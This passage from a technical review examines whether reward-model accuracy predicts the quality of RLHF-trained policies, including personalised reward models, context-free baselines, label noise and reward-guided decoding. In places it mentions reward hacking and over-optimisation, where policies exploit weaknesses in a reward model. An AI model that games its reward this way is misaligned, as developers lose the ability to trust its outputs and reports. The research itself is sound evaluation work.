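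Wen and colleagues included this measure in their comparison, and it did far worse than accuracy. With five responses per prompt, its Spearman correlation with the policy's outcome was 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. The correlations for accuracy on the same responses were 0.66 and 0.67.

A reward model can be well calibrated and useless. If it gives every response almost the same reward, with tiny random differences, it predicts each choice with about 50 per cent confidence and is right about 50 per cent of the time. Poor calibration also doesn't always make a model less useful. Tripling all the rewards of a well-calibrated model makes it overconfident, but best-of-N still returns the same responses.

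The comparison is a little unfair to calibration because Wen and colleagues' main PPO runs had no drift penalty, so the ideal policy was the same at any reward scale. With a penalty, the scale affects how far the policy moves from its starting point, as the two models of the user who liked short answers showed. Wen and colleagues also did not test log loss. Their results rule out calibration error as a substitute for accuracy, but not as an additional check.

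### Repairing the test pairs

A defender of accuracy can reply that the problem is the choice of pairs in RewardBench and similar collections, and that accuracy on better-chosen pairs might predict the policy's quality well. Several researchers have tried to improve the pairs, with mixed results.

The easiest change is to use more responses per prompt. Five responses to one prompt form ten pairs, so ranking them tests the reward model more thoroughly than a single comparison. Wen and colleagues found that going from two responses to five raised the correlation between accuracy and the outcome from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. However, ranking five responses takes more comparisons. When they held the number of comparisons fixed and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes, extra responses still helped with best-of-N, but the benefit shrank quickly. The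 extra responses made no significant difference for PPO.

The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO, which pushes the policy further towards high rewards. Compared with using the original RewardBench pairs, taking all the responses from the policy under study lowered the correlation for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64 but raised it for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65. This is weaker support for testing on the policy's own responses than the Pythia experiment might suggest.

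Matching the prompts to the intended use helped only with best-of-N, where accuracy on maths pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on chat pairs. Under PPO, the correlation between accuracy on maths pairs and the maths outcome was only 0.15.

### Votes from people on the trained policies

Frick and colleagues tested the idea using human judgments to measure both the accuracy of reward models and the quality of the language models trained with them. Their test set, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare responses from two anonymous language models, and vote for one. The votes come from 6,120 people and the responses from 20 leading models of the time.

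The researchers chose nine popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model generated 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and one of the others became the rejected one. The researchers then trained the language model on these pairs with DPO. They put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes in comparisons among these models and three others without this training.

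The best of the nine had a rating of 1,216 and the worst 1,172. On Chatbot Arena's scale, a 44-point gap means that people prefer the better model's response about 56 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the extra training had a rating of 1,178, so four of the nine reward models apparently produced no improvement. However, the ratings are uncertain by about ten points either way, which makes small differences meaningless. One of the four was Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the nine.

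Of the measures Frick and colleagues computed from the human votes, plain accuracy best predicted these ratings. They report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluation overall. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the same nine models. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models as a whole was almost unrelated to the outcome, so judging individual pairs correctly seems to be what matters. A reward model's score in its weakest subject was also more informative than its average across subjects, perhaps because training exploits its weaknesses.

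PPE is the best evidence that accuracy can be a useful guide when the pairs are well chosen. But its experiment favours accuracy, because the reward model only had to pick the best of the 16 responses and the better of two, so the size of its rewards never entered training. Frick and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to PPO, where over-optimisation could be more serious.

### RewardBench 2 and mismatched reward models

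*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts were written by people and previously unpublished, so that the test does not overlap with the tasks on which developers later evaluate policies. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the score also depends on whether the reward gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

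The new test, RewardBench 2, predicted performance in best-of-N very well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to questions in maths, programming, general knowledge and other subjects. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write the responses, because stronger ones got most of the answers right and so the responses differed little in quality. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy.

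They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, from a starting policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The poorest reward models led to worse policies, so a very low score on RewardBench 2 was a rough warning. But reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies that were all about equally good. One reward model scored 60.0 and produced a policy averaging 59.5, and another scored 68.7 and produced one averaging 59.8.

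Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than that. Malik and colleagues' policy was a version of Tülu 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Policy quality dropped sharply when the reward model had been trained from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a model in the Tülu family. It also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The same reward models did well in best-of-N sampling. Scores on test sets other than RewardBench 2 also failed to predict the PPO results.

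This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that the best reward model depends on the policy, though it does not show that low reward variance caused the drop. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the way the top-scoring reward model was made, starting from their own language model, rather than use that reward model off the shelf.

### Checking the reasons as well as the label

Some recent reward models are language models that compare two responses in writing before choosing the better one. Such a model can choose the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. A reward model that prefers the first for its list gets the pair right, but a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write lists.

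Lai and colleagues found two reward models that hardly differed in accuracy. On the HelpSteer3 test set, RRM-32B got 74.7 per cent of the pairs right and Qwen3-14B got 74.1 per cent. They were equally close on RewardBench 2 and on PPE's human votes. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Lai and colleagues also used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to check the two models' written reasons against reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the reasons failed this check for 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

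Lai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score, which counts a pair as correct only if both the verdict and the reason are right. Across the reward models they used to train policies, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy quality at 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE. The stricter score's correlations were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

The contrast between ordinary accuracy and the stricter score is smaller than it looks, because it appears to rest on seven reward models, including RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed. Without RRM-32B, Lai and colleagues' published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still has the higher correlation on every test set, but ordinary accuracy no longer looks uninformative.

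Better evidence comes from the reward models they trained only to give correct verdicts. This training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6 on eight tasks, compared with 58.1 when the reward model had no such training. When the reward model was trained on reasons as well as verdicts, its accuracy was almost the same, at 89.8 per cent, but the policy's average rose to 59.7.

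The stricter score only works for reward models that output reasons, so it cannot test NP-BTL or other models that return only a number. It also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the models' reasons against them.

### How firm the correlations are

All these correlations treat a whole reward model as one observation, so thousands of test pairs do not make up for a small number of models. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a correlation, Fisher's transformation, gives the following approximate 95 per cent intervals:

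| Study and use of the reward | Score | Reward models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |
| Same | Reward variance | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| Frick and colleagues, DPO | PPE | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-N | RewardBench 2 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
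| Lai and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Same | Accuracy and reasons on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

(The formula does not suit Wen and colleagues' study, because its 90 combinations share ten reward models.) Only the best-of-N result is at all precise. Lai and colleagues' data are compatible with accuracy being either a very good guide or a misleading one.

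The intervals also assume that the reward models are a random sample, and none of these sets is. A correlation tends to be higher when the models differ widely in accuracy. Malik and colleagues included a wide range, while Frick and colleagues chose nine models that already scored well on RewardBench, and six of Lai and colleagues' seven score between 72.9 and 75.5 per cent on HelpSteer3. A developer is usually choosing among a few good reward models, so a correlation of 0.87 across good and bad ones overstates how much accuracy will help.

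## What the choice of target pairs makes the score measure

A conditional reward model can score 90 per cent on target pairs without using the context. If nearly everyone would choose the same response in nearly every pair, a model that predicts the popular choice does well for every user. A high score is therefore evidence that the model adapts to users only if users disagree about the pairs and nothing else reveals which response was chosen.

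### How well a model can do without context

Call a pair conflicting if two kinds of user would label it in opposite ways, and let c be the share of target pairs that conflict. Suppose that the two kinds are equally common and never make mistakes. On a pair that doesn't conflict, a model without context can be right for everybody. On a conflicting pair it is right for one kind of user and wrong for the other, so it averages 50 per cent whichever response it prefers. Its accuracy is therefore at most

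(1 − c) × 1 + c × ½ = 1 − c/2.

The context-free baseline is the accuracy a model reaches on the same target pairs when it receives no context pairs. If two kinds of user are equally common and their preferences conflict on a share c of the pairs, this baseline can be at most 1 − c/2. That ceiling is 95 per cent when a tenth of the pairs conflict, 75 per cent when half do and 50 per cent when all do. If one kind of user makes up a larger share p of the population, the ceiling rises to 1 − c(1 − p). With p at 0.8 and half the pairs conflicting, a model can score 90 per cent by always predicting the majority's preference.

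The artificial population that Kobalczyk and colleagues used to test NP-BTL provides a check. Its responses were numbers between 0 and 1, and the two kinds of user differed only above 0.5, where the first preferred larger numbers and the second smaller ones. If two numbers are drawn at random, both are below 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the users agree. Both are above 0.5 another quarter of the time, and the users disagree. In the remaining half, one number lies on each side of 0.5. The first kind of user always prefers the larger number and the second prefers it half the time, so they disagree on half of these pairs. Therefore c is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the ceiling is 75 per cent, which matches the reported baseline and NP-BTL's 75.2 per cent with no context.

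An appendix to the same paper gives the range as −1 to 1. Only a quarter of the numbers would then lie above 0.5, one pair in eight would conflict, and the ceiling would be about 94 per cent. The reported 75 per cent almost certainly comes from the narrower range, so the discrepancy is harmless. But the users and their rewards are the same in both versions, and the baseline differs by 19 points only because one version includes more pairs that all users agree on.

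There is also a ceiling for models that do use the context. In this population a single conflicting context pair reveals which kind of user is choosing. If none of the N_C context pairs conflicts, the model is no better off than without context. The best possible accuracy is therefore

1 − (c/2) × (1 − c)^N_C,

or 87.5 per cent with one context pair, 96.9 with three and 99.2 with five. NP-BTL scored 80.0, 88.2 and 93.6. It clearly used the context, but it got less out of the pairs than they contained.

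*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a game to extend the comparison to any mixture of users. A player picks one of two responses and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let q be a user's probability of preferring the first response, and let E be the average over users. Without knowing the user, the player can win at most a share max(E[q], 1 − E[q]) of the rounds. A player who knows the user before picking can win E[max(q, 1 − q)], which is never less. The difference is the most that context could add on that pair.

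If 51 per cent of users always prefer the first response and 49 per cent always prefer the second, knowing each user's preferences raises the best possible accuracy from 51 to 100 per cent, a difference of 49 points. If every user prefers the first response with probability 0.51, the difference is zero. The pooled labels look the same in both cases.

### What one context pair can reveal

Kobalczyk and colleagues also worked out how the overlap between users' tastes limits what a model can learn from one choice. In their setup, each response has two scores, say for helpfulness and honesty, which follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. Half the users always choose the more helpful response, and half always choose the more honest one. The more helpful response is always the more honest one when ρ is 1, and always the less honest one when ρ is −1.

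Given one context pair, the best possible guess about which kind of user made the choice is wrong with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π).

The reasoning is short. If the pair conflicts, the choice settles the matter. If it doesn't, both kinds of user would have made the same choice, and the guess is wrong half the time. The error is therefore half the probability that the pair does not conflict, and for normally distributed scores that probability is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. Adding the two accuracy ceilings from above, for target pairs drawn from the same distribution, gives:

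| ρ | Conflicting pairs (%) | Error in identifying the user (%) | Best accuracy without context (%) | Best accuracy with one context pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| −0.7 | 74.7 | 12.7 | 62.7 | 90.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 87.5 |
| 0.7 | 25.3 | 37.3 | 87.3 | 90.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

An ideal model scores 90.5 per cent both when ρ is −0.7 and when it is 0.7, but the context pair adds 28 percentage points at −0.7 and only three at 0.7. When ρ is 1, predicting the target pairs doesn't require knowing which kind of user is involved, so the model scores 100 per cent without that information.

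Kobalczyk and colleagues trained four versions of NP-BTL on simulated data, with ρ at −1, −0.7, 0 and 0.7. All four came close to the theoretical error rate, but the error grew as the correlation in the training data rose. They then trained three more versions on the simulated helpfulness and honesty users from UltraFeedback, with conflict rates of 50, 75 and 100 per cent. In the test, every target pair conflicted, and they varied only the share of conflicting pairs in the context.

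Accuracy fell for all three versions as fewer context pairs conflicted, as expected if the model relies on those pairs to identify the user. The version trained at 50 per cent did significantly worse than the other two. A likely reason is that a model can lower much of its training loss on such data by learning the preferences that both kinds of user share, so it gets less training in distinguishing them. A new user could compensate for uninformative context pairs by labelling more of them, but that would not fix a model that never learned to use them well.

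Using only conflicting target pairs tests adaptation strictly. Accuracy on these pairs doesn't estimate how often the model will be right in ordinary use, because helpful answers are usually honest too and most real pairs may not conflict.

### Wrong labels and real disagreement

So far every user has labelled every pair according to her own taste. Real people misread responses and click the wrong button. Suppose each target label has a probability e of being the opposite of what the user really prefers, whatever the pair. A model that predicts the true preference with probability a will match the recorded label if both are right or both are wrong:

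observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong (e = 0.2), a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 74 per cent, and a perfect model scores 80. Label errors multiply the difference between any two models' scores by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 here. If half the pairs conflict, the gap between the best model without context and a perfect one narrows from 25 points (75 against 100) to 15 (65 against 80).

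A developer who knows e can solve the formula for a, but the result will tend to be too high. People make most of their labeling mistakes on close calls, where reward models are often close to guessing too, and flipping a label does not lower the expected score of a model that is guessing. Wrong labels in the context are a separate problem, because they mislead the model about what kind of user it is judging for.

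Finding e is harder than it looks. An obvious source is the rate at which annotators agree with each other, but that rate mixes mistakes with differences in taste. Take two populations:

- In the first, nobody makes mistakes, there are two equally common kinds of user, and half the pairs conflict. Two randomly chosen people agree on 75 per cent of pairs.
- In the second, everyone has the same taste and mislabels 14.6 per cent of pairs. Two people again agree on 75 per cent, because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong.

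Context could raise accuracy from 75 to 100 per cent in the first population. In the second it could add nothing, and no model could score above about 85 per cent. To separate the two, a researcher can have the same person label some pairs twice, some time apart and with the responses in a different order. A person contradicts herself on a share 2e(1 − e) of these pairs, which gives e. Any further disagreement between people then reflects taste. (If she remembers her first answer, the estimate of e will be too low.)

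Without repeated labels, a modest score on real choices is hard to interpret. In the food-choice data of Sun and colleagues, GPT-2 with 16 context pairs predicted 67.5 per cent of choices by people like those in its training data. Much of the shortfall could have come from people choosing inconsistently. But accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent when the model also received their response times, so inconsistent choices were not the only limit.

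### Shortcuts

A model can also score well by detecting a feature of the chosen responses that has nothing to do with the user. Rezk and colleagues found this problem while building Pref-LaMP, a test set made from researchers' abstracts and titles. The chosen response to each abstract is the title its author gave it. Rezk and colleagues initially used a language model to write the rejected titles. They found that a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, could separate the two by detecting traces of machine writing. A reward model could have used the same traces to score well without learning any author's preferences.

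They switched to rejected titles written by people, taken from papers with similar abstracts. This removes the traces of machine writing but probably leaves another shortcut. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a model can often find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. An ordinary reward model with no information about the author gets 85.0 per cent of these pairs right. Rezk and colleagues tested seven personalised reward models, of which the best also scored 85.0 per cent and the other six scored between 43.6 and 67.3. The pairs test whether a model can recognise the right title, and knowledge of the author seems to explain little of the score.

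### Pairs built to differ in personal fit

One way to address these problems is to write pairs in which both responses are good but only one suits the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Personalized RewardBench* for 2,830 questions, each from a different user. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. They come from LaMP-QA, an existing collection that also lists what each user wanted the answer to cover, usually about five points. The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote both responses, with instructions to address these points in the chosen one and avoid them in the rejected one.

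Five annotators then rated the responses from 1 to 5. On coverage of the user's own points, chosen responses averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The rejected responses also scored 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness in every area. These ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the responses differ only in personal fit. The gaps in these other qualities are small, but a reward model can use them to favour the chosen response without any information about the user.

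Ma and colleagues tested 17 ready-made reward models and language models on the pairs without showing them the user's profile (up to ten of the user's earlier questions). If the pairs differed only in ways that depend on the user, accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. Most models scored between 60 and 75 per cent. The best, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 75.94 per cent on lifestyle questions, 75.5 on society and 72.4 on arts.

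Their explanation is that what one person wants often overlaps with what everyone wants. In one example, the user's points included communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer encouraged an open conversation with the supervisor and the rejected one focused on technical detail instead, so the chosen answer is better by general good sense. This explanation is plausible, and it means many of the pairs do not conflict. If people fell into two equally large camps, 75.94 per cent accuracy without context would mean that at most about 48 per cent of the lifestyle pairs conflict.

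When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 per cent. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences that are truly personal. But Gemini-3-Flash wrote the responses from the same list, so the result shows that the pairs follow the lists. It doesn't show how much of a list can be inferred from the user's earlier questions, which is the inference a personalised reward model has to make.

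The researchers also tested whether style alone could predict the label. A classifier given only the frequency of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", in each response was right 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Another, which used features such as length and punctuation, did about as well. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone cannot reliably separate the responses. Yet on arts questions the function-word classifier scored 65.0 per cent, higher than nine of the 17 ready-made models. It had the advantage of training on pairs from the same test set, and the researchers could check it on only a fifth of the users. Still, style carries some information about the label, and a reward model trained on pairs made in the same way could learn to use that information.

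The ready-made models don't appear to have relied on wording. Ma and colleagues had another language model paraphrase every response, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. Paraphrasing keeps the content of a response, so the differences in relevance and helpfulness would have remained. The paper doesn't explain why one of the six models averages 62.0 per cent before paraphrasing but 68.5 in the main results.

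In the same study, a language-model judge and the human annotators preferred the same response in 97.5 per cent of pairs. This does not mean that e is 2.5 per cent, because the annotators were checking responses against someone else's list, and the responses had been written to pass or fail that check. Ma and colleagues also divided the pairs among the five annotators, so the ratings provide little evidence of how often two people agree.

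### New pairs, new prompts and new users

How much a score shows also depends on what the researcher kept out of training. Keeping out the target pairs is the minimum, but it can leave in a lot of information about the same responses. Suppose a user's context includes a pair in which response A beat response B, and a target pair compares A with a third response to the same prompt. A model can favour A because it won before, without learning anything about the user's taste that would apply to another prompt. Holding out whole prompts prevents this.

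Scoring a model on new users tests what Barreto and colleagues call inter-user generalisation, which a model cannot achieve by storing separate parameters for each known user. But the new users may have labelled pairs that the model saw in training. Rezk and colleagues examined a data set behind PReF, one of the personalised reward models they tested. It contains 1,809 different pairs, each labelled by exactly 50 simulated users. If a researcher held out some of these users but still trained on all the pairs, a model could memorise which response was popular in each pair and do well for new users who share the majority's taste. The safest split keeps both the test users and their prompts out of training.

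New users may also be of a kind included in the training data. Kobalczyk and colleagues generated a new user for every test task, but each one was either a helpfulness user or an honesty user. NP-BTL had trained on thousands of choices by both kinds, so it only had to infer which kind each user was. Sun and colleagues ran a harder test, a simulation with a new kind of user. GPT-2's accuracy fell by 23 points, while that of their much simpler linear-attention model fell by 15, from 93.6 to 78.3 per cent. The two models were almost equally accurate for familiar kinds of user, so a test with only those users would not have revealed the nine-point difference between them on the new kind.

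### Controls that isolate adaptation

The simplest control is to score a model without context on the same target pairs. Rezk and colleagues did this on three data sets, using an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices and testing on users held out of training:

| Data set | Ordinary reward model (%) | Best personalised model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries, two styles of preference) | 73.7 | 87.0 |
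| PRISM (conversations with real users) | 64.5 | 62.7 |
| Pref-LaMP (titles) | 85.0 | 85.0 |

Compared with the control, personalisation gains 13 points on TLDR and none on Pref-LaMP, although a reader who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that it works about equally well on both. On PRISM, every personalised model did worse than the ordinary one. Rezk and colleagues attribute some of these failures to published code that does not reproduce the reported results, so better implementations might do better.

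Another way to run this control is to give the conditional model an empty context. This is a fair comparison for NP-BTL, whose training included tasks with no context pairs. A model that has never seen an empty context may handle it badly, which would make the context look more useful than it is. It is safer to report both versions of the control and compare the conditional model with the stronger one.

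The control must also contain no context. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of personalised reward model on two sizes of language model, with and without what they call the user's profile. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the larger language model but in only five of 15 with the smaller one. However, two of the five kinds still received some information about the user in the "without" condition, and lacked only a written summary of her interests. For those two, the comparison measures what the summary adds and could easily miss a benefit from the rest of the profile.

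A model can beat the context-free baseline without learning the user's preferences, because context pairs also contain information about what sort of prompt to expect and what good responses to it look like. More context also raised accuracy in Hong and colleagues' RM-Bench experiment, where the pairs shared a subject area but did not come from any one person. Giving the model another user's context pairs tests for this, because it changes the person while keeping the format and subject matter the same.

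If two kinds of user are equally common and the model identifies them perfectly, the borrowed context comes from a user of the same kind half the time, and the model gets every pair right. The other half of the time, it gets every conflicting pair wrong, so its average score is 1 − c/2, the same as the best model without context. If the researcher always borrows from the opposite kind, the score drops to 1 − c. A model that scores equally well with the user's own context and a stranger's is not using anything personal in the context.

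Reporting accuracy separately on conflicting pairs gives the most direct evidence of whether a model has learned to tell users apart. Suppose a quarter of the pairs conflict and two models both score 80 per cent overall. The first gets 90 per cent of the ordinary pairs and 50 per cent of the conflicting ones right, while the second gets 80 per cent of each. The first model predicts what people like in general better, but only the second has learned to distinguish between users.

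A researcher can compute which pairs simulated users disagree on, but finding these pairs for real people requires several people's labels for the same pair, which popular data sets often lack. In PRISM, for example, users held separate conversations, so their prompts do not overlap. When personalised models fail to beat the ordinary one on PRISM, we cannot tell from the data whether the models missed the users' differences or the pairs contained few differences to find. Selecting the pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong is a poor substitute, because these also include mislabelled pairs and the model's own mistakes.

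## Whether the score predicts behaviour when the reward is fitted to a user

The studies that compared accuracy with policy quality, including Wen and colleagues' experiment with ten reward models, used rewards that are the same for everybody. A conditional reward model has to infer a person's taste from a few choices, so accuracy could be a better or worse guide to its usefulness. Cai and colleagues expect more reward hacking with personalised rewards, because a reward learned from one person's narrow feedback is more likely to contain mistakes that a policy can exploit.

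Two groups have studied whether accuracy predicts behaviour on personalised data, and they disagree. Rezk and colleagues write that target accuracy "fails catastrophically as a selection criterion", whereas Ma and colleagues call accuracy on Personalized RewardBench "a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy".

### Guided decoding and policy accuracy

Rezk and colleagues compared several published ways of fitting a reward to a user. LoRe and PReF compute a weighted sum of shared quantities and adjust only the weights for each user. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical tastes, and VPL compresses the context pairs into a vector. Two simple baselines, MPU and MPU-Avg, give each user a separate small network. They also included three reward models with no information about the user: an ordinary one, a version that averages its reward over all the tokens in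 a response, and GenARM, which learns to rate one token at a time.

They steered the policy by reward-guided decoding, which at each step keeps the candidate token with the highest

score = log π(token) + λ × r(token),

where π is the policy's probability for the token, r is the reward for the text with that token added, and the guidance weight λ determines how much the reward counts. To compute policy accuracy, they added up these scores over every token of each response in a target pair. The pair counts as correct if the chosen response has the higher total. Policy accuracy therefore tests the rule that steers the policy, but on responses that already exist.

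Because the scores are added up over tokens, giving every token the same reward can change which response scores higher. Suppose a response of 10 tokens has a log-probability of −20 and one of 14 tokens has −26, so the shorter response scores higher under the policy alone. If λ × r is 2 for every token, the totals become 0 and 2, and the longer response scores higher. Yet this reward doesn't affect what the policy writes, because every candidate token gets the same bonus. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change target accuracy either, so two reward models can have the same target accuracy and produce the same text but differ in policy accuracy.

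### TLDR and PRISM

On TLDR, the set of summaries, Rezk and colleagues trained on 10 users with about 2,100 choices each, then adapted the models to 31 new users with 100 choices each. The reward models had 135 million parameters and the policies had between 135 million and 1.7 billion. Eight methods could guide decoding:

| Method | Target accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy, 135M policy (%) | Policy accuracy, 1.7B policy (%) |
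|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| Ordinary reward model | 73.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| GenARM | 53.7 | 53.1 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary, averaged over tokens | 38.7 | 53.1 | 62.5 |
| Policy without a reward | – | 62.0 | 64.6 |

Kendall's tau summarises the relationship between a method's reward-model accuracy and its policy accuracy. It is the number of pairs of methods in which the more accurate method also has the higher policy accuracy, minus the number in which it has the lower, divided by the total number of pairs (28 for eight methods). The published values are 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09 for the three policy sizes. A tau of 0.08 means that the more accurate method has the higher policy accuracy in 54 per cent of pairs.

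The values calculated from the eight methods' averages are even lower, at 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14, perhaps because the published figures treat each training run as a separate observation. But a developer who took the most accurate method that can guide decoding would have chosen LoRe, which has by far the best policy accuracy at every size. PAL had a higher target accuracy, 87.0 per cent, but does not support guided decoding.

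Much of the disorder in the ranking below LoRe comes from the two least accurate methods, GenARM and the token-averaged model. Their target accuracies are 15 points apart, yet their policy accuracies never differ by more than 0.3 points at any policy size. Rezk and colleagues tuned λ for each reward model to maximise policy accuracy on the training users, which may have made λ so small for these two that the policy's own probabilities decided nearly every pair. A bad reward given very little weight can then outrank a better one given a lot, as happens with the two larger policies.

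PRISM has about 22 choices for each of 1,232 training users and 15 for each of 139 new users. Rezk and colleagues computed policy accuracy on a subset with one target pair per user. On that subset, the ordinary reward model was right 77.9 per cent of the time, and the personalised ones were right between 52.8 and 74.3 per cent of the time. Tau was between 0.17 and 0.29 for policies of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

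Rezk and colleagues stress that VPL had the highest policy accuracy on PRISM despite being almost ten points behind the ordinary model in target accuracy, but their detailed results show this only for the two smaller policies. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the ordinary model leads, with 64.5 per cent against 64.0 and 63.8. Choosing the model with the highest target accuracy would have given the best policy accuracy at the larger sizes and the second best at the smaller ones, less than two points behind VPL.

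The personalised models may also have adapted little to each user. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL can learn to ignore the user's choices. They reversed every label in the context, which should make the model infer the opposite taste. In the failed cases the user's vector stayed the same, so the model had become an ordinary reward model. They also saw different kinds of user merge into a single cluster on data based on UltraFeedback. If something similar happened on PRISM, we can learn little from the correlation there about conditional models that work properly.

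### Writing a researcher's title

Rezk and colleagues used Pref-LaMP to test what a steered policy writes. The policy writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and they compare it with the researcher's own title. Their main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If the researcher wrote "Learning to Rank from Sparse Clicks" and the policy writes "Ordering Results with Few Clicks", the titles have six and five words and share one. ROUGE-1 is then 2 × 1 / (6 + 5), or about 18 on a scale of 100.

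These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy:

| Method | Target accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1 | Standard deviation of ROUGE-1 between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0 | 45.96 | 0.04 |
| LoRe-Alt (LoRe with alternating training) | 85.0 | 41.07 | 8.42 |
| Ordinary, averaged over tokens | 84.7 | 38.91 | 4.31 |
| GenARM | 83.9 | 45.17 | 0.53 |
| MPU-Avg | 67.3 | 45.92 | 0.04 |
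| LoRe | 65.6 | 45.97 | 0.03 |
| MPU | 65.3 | 45.56 | 0.66 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 45.82 | 0.18 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 37.57 | 14.22 |
| Policy without a reward | – | 45.46 | 0.00 |
| Eight random examples in the prompt | – | 47.42 | 0.22 |
| Eight retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 48.90 | 0.02 |

The ordinary reward model and LoRe differ by 19 points in target accuracy but by 0.01 in ROUGE-1. Across the four policy sizes, tau between target accuracy and ROUGE-1 ranges from −0.15 to −0.11.

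Variation between runs also helps to explain the near-identical scores. The standard deviation between runs is 7.9 points for LoRe's target accuracy but 0.03 for its ROUGE-1. Reward models that vary so much would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if they strongly influenced the wording. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues tuned λ on a combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, which discourages any λ that moves the policy far from good titles. The reward therefore most likely had little influence on most of these titles. If so, the results show that guided decoding achieved little here, and they are only weak evidence about the value of accuracy.

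Putting a user's past choices in the policy's prompt worked better than reward guidance for the policies with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but worse for smaller ones. At 3 billion, eight retrieved examples scored 46.8, compared with 45.2 for the best reward-guided method, and the lead grew to almost three points at 7 billion. The larger policies had an advantage because they read the examples themselves, while the guidance came from a reward model with only half a billion parameters. Part of the gain may also not come from personalisation, since examples from any researcher would show the policy what a paper title looks like. Still, a developer with a few choices from each user should try this simpler method before fitting a reward.

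Word overlap is a crude measure of whether a user would like a title, because much of the overlap comes from the paper's subject and an author might be happy with many other titles. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, defend the measure by arguing that the user wrote the reference, so its exact words reflect her stylistic choices, which a measure of meaning would obscure. That argument is fair for personal prose but weaker for technical titles. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meaning. The ordinary model, LoRe, MPU-Avg and PReF scored within 0.04 points of each other on it at 7 billion parameters, so the pattern doesn't depend on exact wording.

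### Why reward models approve of their own output

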